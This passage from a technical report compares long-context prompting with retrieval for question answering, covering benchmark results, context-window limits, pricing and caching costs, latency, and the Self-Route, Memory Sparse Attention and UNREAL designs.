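| Banerjee and colleagues, QASPER-MP | Yes | Two formats | No | No | 38 |

A strong reader whose window holds the entire text usually does at least as well with the whole text as with a modest amount of retrieved text. A weak reader, or one whose window is too short, often does better with retrieval. This effect of reader strength has the best support. Different groups found it in tests from 2023 to 2026, and the retrieval set-up can't easily explain it in *SagaScale*, which used the same set-up for every model.

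The size of the long prompt's lead is much less certain. On QuALITY, whose documents all fit in the window, the whole text beat retrieval by 4.3 points in the test by Xu and colleagues and by 8.8 in the test by Li and colleagues. Against retrieval that supplied up to 8,000 tokens of chunks in document order, it was ahead by only 0.8 points with GPT-4o and slightly behind with GPT-4o mini. Leads of 10 to 35 points appeared mainly when retrieval returned a few chunks or the long prompt included the gold articles.

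Whether a question is one-hop or multi-hop predicts little about which method does better in these tests. Including the whole text tends to work better for continuous stories. Retrieval did better on questions with many scattered answers in LOFT and on dialogues in Li and colleagues' results, but each of those findings rests on one or two small datasets.

A more decisive test would use the *SagaScale* novels and a strong reader model to compare the whole novel with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of retrieved passages, kept in book order. The En.MC results suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro's 19-point lead would shrink, but they don't show whether it would disappear.

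## Collection size, cost and delay

Even a model that reads long prompts perfectly can replace the retriever only if the collection fits in its context window and users will accept the price and the wait. A designer can estimate the collection's size, the price and the wait before running any experiment.

### What fits in a window

Karpukhin and colleagues split a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) gives an average passage length of about 140 tokens, so the whole collection is about 2.9 billion tokens, or roughly 2,900 windows of a million tokens each. At $8 per million input tokens, reading it all would cost about $23,500 per question, and another step would still have to combine the 2,900 partial answers. Wikipedia has also grown since 2018.

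MultiHop-RAG, the news collection that Banerjee and colleagues searched, has 609 articles totaling 1.2 million tokens, slightly too many for one context window. A team could split the articles between two prompts and merge the answers, but the facts needed for a multi-hop question may then end up in different prompts.

The advertised window is also larger than the space available for documents. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens but accepts at most 922,000 as input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same text can also take up more tokens in one model than in another. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may produce up to 35% more tokens than its older one, so a collection that used to count as 800,000 tokens could come to 1.08 million and no longer fit.

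### The price of one question

Suppose a collection has 800,000 tokens, measured with the chosen model's tokenizer. Long-context prompting sends all of them with every question. If a retriever instead returns 20 passages of 200 tokens each, the prompt includes 4,000 tokens from the collection, which is 200 times fewer.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens. OpenAI charges $10 for GPT-6 Astra but doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 input tokens. Google charges $0.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash through December 2026 and $1.50 after that. The table shows the input cost of one question at the December prices. Its last row uses the discounted rate for text that the provider has already processed.

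| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | $6.40 | $16.00 | $0.60 |
| 20 retrieved passages | $0.032 | $0.040 | $0.003 |
| Whole collection, already processed | $0.16 | $1.60 | $0.06 |

The ratio of total costs is less than 200 to 1 because output costs the same for both methods. If Claude Fable 5.2 writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer at $40 per million, the output adds $0.08 to each total. The totals are then $6.48 and $0.11, a ratio of about 58. These figures leave out the cost of running the retriever, which is usually small for a collection of this size.

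### When caching pays

The discount in the last row comes from prompt caching. The provider stores the model's internal results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts with the same text. So the collection has to come first and the question last.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. The page predates Claude Fable 5.2, but if the same multipliers apply, storing the example collection costs $8.00 for five minutes or $12.80 for an hour. The table compares the total input cost for a number of questions asked while the cache lasts.

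| Questions | No cache | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache | 20 retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.40 | $8.00 | $12.80 | $0.03 |
| 2 | $12.80 | $8.16 | $12.96 | $0.06 |
| 3 | $19.20 | $8.32 | $13.12 | $0.10 |
| 100 | $640.00 | $23.84 | $28.64 | $3.20 |

The five-minute cache saves money starting with the second question, and the one-hour cache starting with the third. But if people ask only one question every two hours, both caches expire before the next question, and caching costs more than sending the collection at the normal price.

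In this example, caching never makes the long prompt cheaper than retrieving 20 short passages, but it can make it cheaper than retrieving much more text. With Claude Fable 5.2, reading 800,000 cached tokens costs as much as reading 20,000 new ones, and the retrieval systems that did best on novels used 30,000 tokens or more. Compared with retrieving 50,000 tokens, which costs $0.40 per question, the long prompt with a five-minute cache is cheaper in total from the 33rd question. The argument for caching is weaker with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, because reading 800,000 cached tokens costs as much as reading 80,000 new ones with Gemini and 160,000 with GPT-6.

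Google also charges $0.50 per million tokens per hour to store cached text for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That is $9.60 a day for the example collection, and the rate doubles in January 2027. A busy help desk would hardly notice this charge, but a team that asks five questions a day would pay more for storage than the $3.00 it costs to send the collection five times.

Changing the collection also costs money, because a cache is valid only up to the first token that differs. If someone edits a document at the start of the prompt, the provider has to store all 800,000 tokens again, for $8.00 at the five-minute rate. An edit halfway through costs about $4.00. Adding a 2,000-token article at the end costs two cents, so it makes sense to put the documents that change most often last. A retrieval system re-encodes only the changed passages, wherever they are.

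### How long the answer takes

To process a prompt, a standard model compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 800,000 tokens requires 40,000 times as many comparisons as one of 4,000. Many newer models reduce this difference by using forms of attention that need less computation in some of their layers.

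Kinderman and colleagues measured how long four open models took to produce the first word of an answer on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU), given full prompts of up to 256,000 tokens. They projected the times when one reading would take more than 75 seconds or exceed the GPU's memory. From about 32,000 tokens upwards, it was faster to pick ten short chunks and read only those, even though the model also had to encode the whole text to pick them. The wait is shorter still if a system has encoded the collection in advance.

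The timings leave out the small overhead of passing text from one stage to the next. Commercial providers spread long prompts over many chips, so the 75 seconds is a poor guide to how long GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would take. Caching also shortens the wait, because the model doesn't have to process the collection again.

### Self-Route

A system can also pay for the long prompt only when retrieval falls short. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* proposed a method of this kind, called Self-Route:

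1. The system retrieves the five best chunks of 300 words and gives them to the model with the question. The prompt tells the model to write "unanswerable" if the text isn't enough to answer it.
2. If the model gives an answer, the system accepts it and stops.
3. If the model writes "unanswerable", the system asks again with the whole text in the prompt.

In one study, the model gave exactly the same output with retrieval as with the whole text for 63% of questions, including many it got wrong. For those questions, the extra money spent on the long prompt did not change the output.

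The table shows averages over the nine datasets. The scores are F1, multiple-choice accuracy or, for summaries, a measure of word overlap, all out of 100.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 49.7 | 48.7 | 32.1 |
| Retrieval only | 37.3 | 32.6 | 30.3 |
| Self-Route | 46.4 | 48.9 | 35.3 |
| Questions answered from the chunks | 76.8% | 57.4% | 74.1% |
| Input tokens, compared with the whole text | 38.4% | 61.4% | 38.9% |

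With Self-Route, GPT-4o was as accurate as when it read the whole text, but used 61% of the tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro used 38% of the tokens, but its accuracy was 3.3 points lower than with the whole text. Gemini's results were nearly the same with a different retriever.

Token use is roughly the share of the text retrieved plus the share of questions that need the whole text. Most of the texts in these datasets were short, so five chunks made up 17% of the text on average. In the 800,000-token example, the retrieved passages are only 0.5% of the collection, so the cost depends almost entirely on how often the model declines to answer from them. With Claude Fable 5.2 and no cache, a question would cost about $1.52 on average at Gemini's rate of 23% and $2.76 at GPT-4o's rate of 43%.

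Retrieving more chunks means fewer questions need the whole text, but the first step uses more tokens. In the researchers' tests, retrieving five chunks used the fewest tokens. With 50 chunks, Self-Route used 3% more tokens than giving the model the whole text for every question, again because the texts were short. With a much larger collection, the number of chunks that minimizes token use would probably be higher.

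Self-Route depends on the model declining to answer when it lacks the evidence. If the model gives a false answer in the first step, the system never processes the full text. Suppose the retriever misses the evidence for 20% of questions and the model answers half of those anyway, close to the rate Wang and colleagues measured for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Self-Route then can't correct most of the errors on these questions, which make up 10% of the total.

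The results for long novels fit this explanation. On the multiple-choice questions in En.MC, Gemini answered 62% from the chunks and scored 76.9% with Self-Route, against 85.6% when given the whole novel. GPT-4o answered only 47% from the chunks and scored 77.3%, slightly above the 76.4% it scored with the text cut to fit its window. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's models were more willing to decline to answer. The rate of false answers affects both accuracy and cost, so a team that changes models should measure it again.

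Some of GPT-3.5-Turbo's gains with Self-Route must come from something other than routing. On MuSiQue, it scored 17.9 with the whole text, 16.4 with retrieval and 34.4 with Self-Route. A system that only chooses between two answers can't score more than the sum of their scores, which is 34.3. The answers within Self-Route must have differed from those in the separate tests, perhaps because the prompts were different.

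### Memory Sparse Attention

Other designs build the selection into the model that answers. *MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes Memory Sparse Attention, built on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested with up to 100 million tokens.

The model processes every document separately, once, before anyone asks a question. It compresses each run of 64 tokens into a few lists of numbers, one of which serves as a routing key. When a question arrives, the model compares it with all the routing keys and attends only to the 16 documents that match best. It then writes the identifiers of the documents it selects, and the system adds their original text to the question. This repeats until the model has enough to answer.

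Each document has its own position numbers, starting from zero, so adding documents doesn't create positions that the model never saw in training. Chen and colleagues trained the model on collections of up to 64,000 tokens. They ran the 100-million-token version on two GPUs, keeping the routing keys, about 56 gigabytes, in GPU memory and the rest in ordinary memory.

The main test used MS MARCO, a set of questions people typed into Bing. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 5. The average score fell 8.8%, from 4.02 with a collection of 16,000 tokens to 3.67 with 100 million. The unmodified Qwen3 model's average was already below 1.5 at 512,000 tokens.

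Memory Sparse Attention has a smaller advantage over ordinary retrieval. It averaged 3.76 over nine benchmarks, against 3.58 for the best conventional system, which used a 235-billion-parameter reader and a reranker. Most of that lead comes from MS MARCO. Over the other eight benchmarks, the averages are 3.71 and 3.65, which is still a good result for a model about one sixtieth the size of the conventional system's reader. The conventional system did better on MuSiQue, by 2.61 to 2.21.

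Chen and colleagues also removed parts of an earlier version of the model to see which ones mattered. Without the original text of the chosen documents, its average score on four benchmarks dropped from 3.69 to 2.33. The compressed states were evidently good enough to find the right documents but not to answer from. Without the repeated rounds, the score on HotpotQA fell from 4.02 to 3.25, while the score on Natural Questions stayed at 3.49 to two decimal places. Searching again helped on multi-hop questions but not on one-hop ones, much as it does with a separate retriever.

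### UNREAL

UNREAL, from October 2026, leaves the language model unchanged and trains fewer than 500,000 extra parameters. Kinderman and colleagues tested it with four open models of 4 to 35 billion parameters.

The model encodes each chunk of about 140 tokens separately, and the system stores seven vectors for each chunk, taken from one of the model's middle or later layers. For each question, the system runs the model on a prompt that contains the five best BM25 passages, the question and 64 trained tokens. It condenses the model's internal states at those tokens into four query vectors u. A chunk with stored vectors v gets the score

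s = Σₐ max_b (uₐ · v_b)

so each query vector counts only its best match in the chunk. The system puts the text of the highest-scoring chunks into a new prompt, and the same model answers from it.

On the 21 million Wikipedia passages, UNREAL's all-gold recall at k = 10 was 73.2% on HotpotQA, compared with 49.1% for the best conventional retriever and reranker. The figures were 60.1% and 31.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 14.4% and 8.8% on MuSiQue. With five chunks and a Nemotron model as the reader, exact match on HotpotQA rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. The same reader scored 64.3% when given only the gold passages.

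Part of this gain comes from searching twice, because the BM25 passages can supply names that the question lacks. When Kinderman and colleagues left those passages out, all-gold recall for the Nemotron version fell from 72.9% to 56.7% on HotpotQA, still better than conventional retrieval. On MuSiQue it fell from 13.8% to 8.9%, about the same as the best conventional system.

The same module can select text from a long prompt. On NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens, it raised accuracy from 1.0% to 24.8%, which is still a poor score. On a set of documents of up to 256,000 words, F1 rose from 50.0 to 54.7. Kinderman and colleagues tested only questions whose evidence lies in a few chunks, and they acknowledge that selecting chunks can't solve questions that depend on most of the text.

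### Whether these designs remove retrieval

Both designs remove the separate retrieval model but still retrieve. They encode the collection in advance, score every piece against the question, and give the text of the best few to the answering model. If the evidence ranks too low, it never reaches the answering model, just as with an ordinary retriever. The advantage is that the ranking uses the answering model's own representations, and training can improve it directly.

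Moving retrieval inside the model also makes the stored vectors larger. At two bytes per number, UNREAL's index of Wikipedia for the Nemotron model would take about 790 gigabytes, compared with about 32 for one 768-number embedding per passage. Both designs encode documents or chunks separately, so an update only has to process the ones that changed. Replacing the model means encoding the whole collection again, because the stored states are specific to that model. With a separate retriever, a team can switch to a new reader and keep its index.
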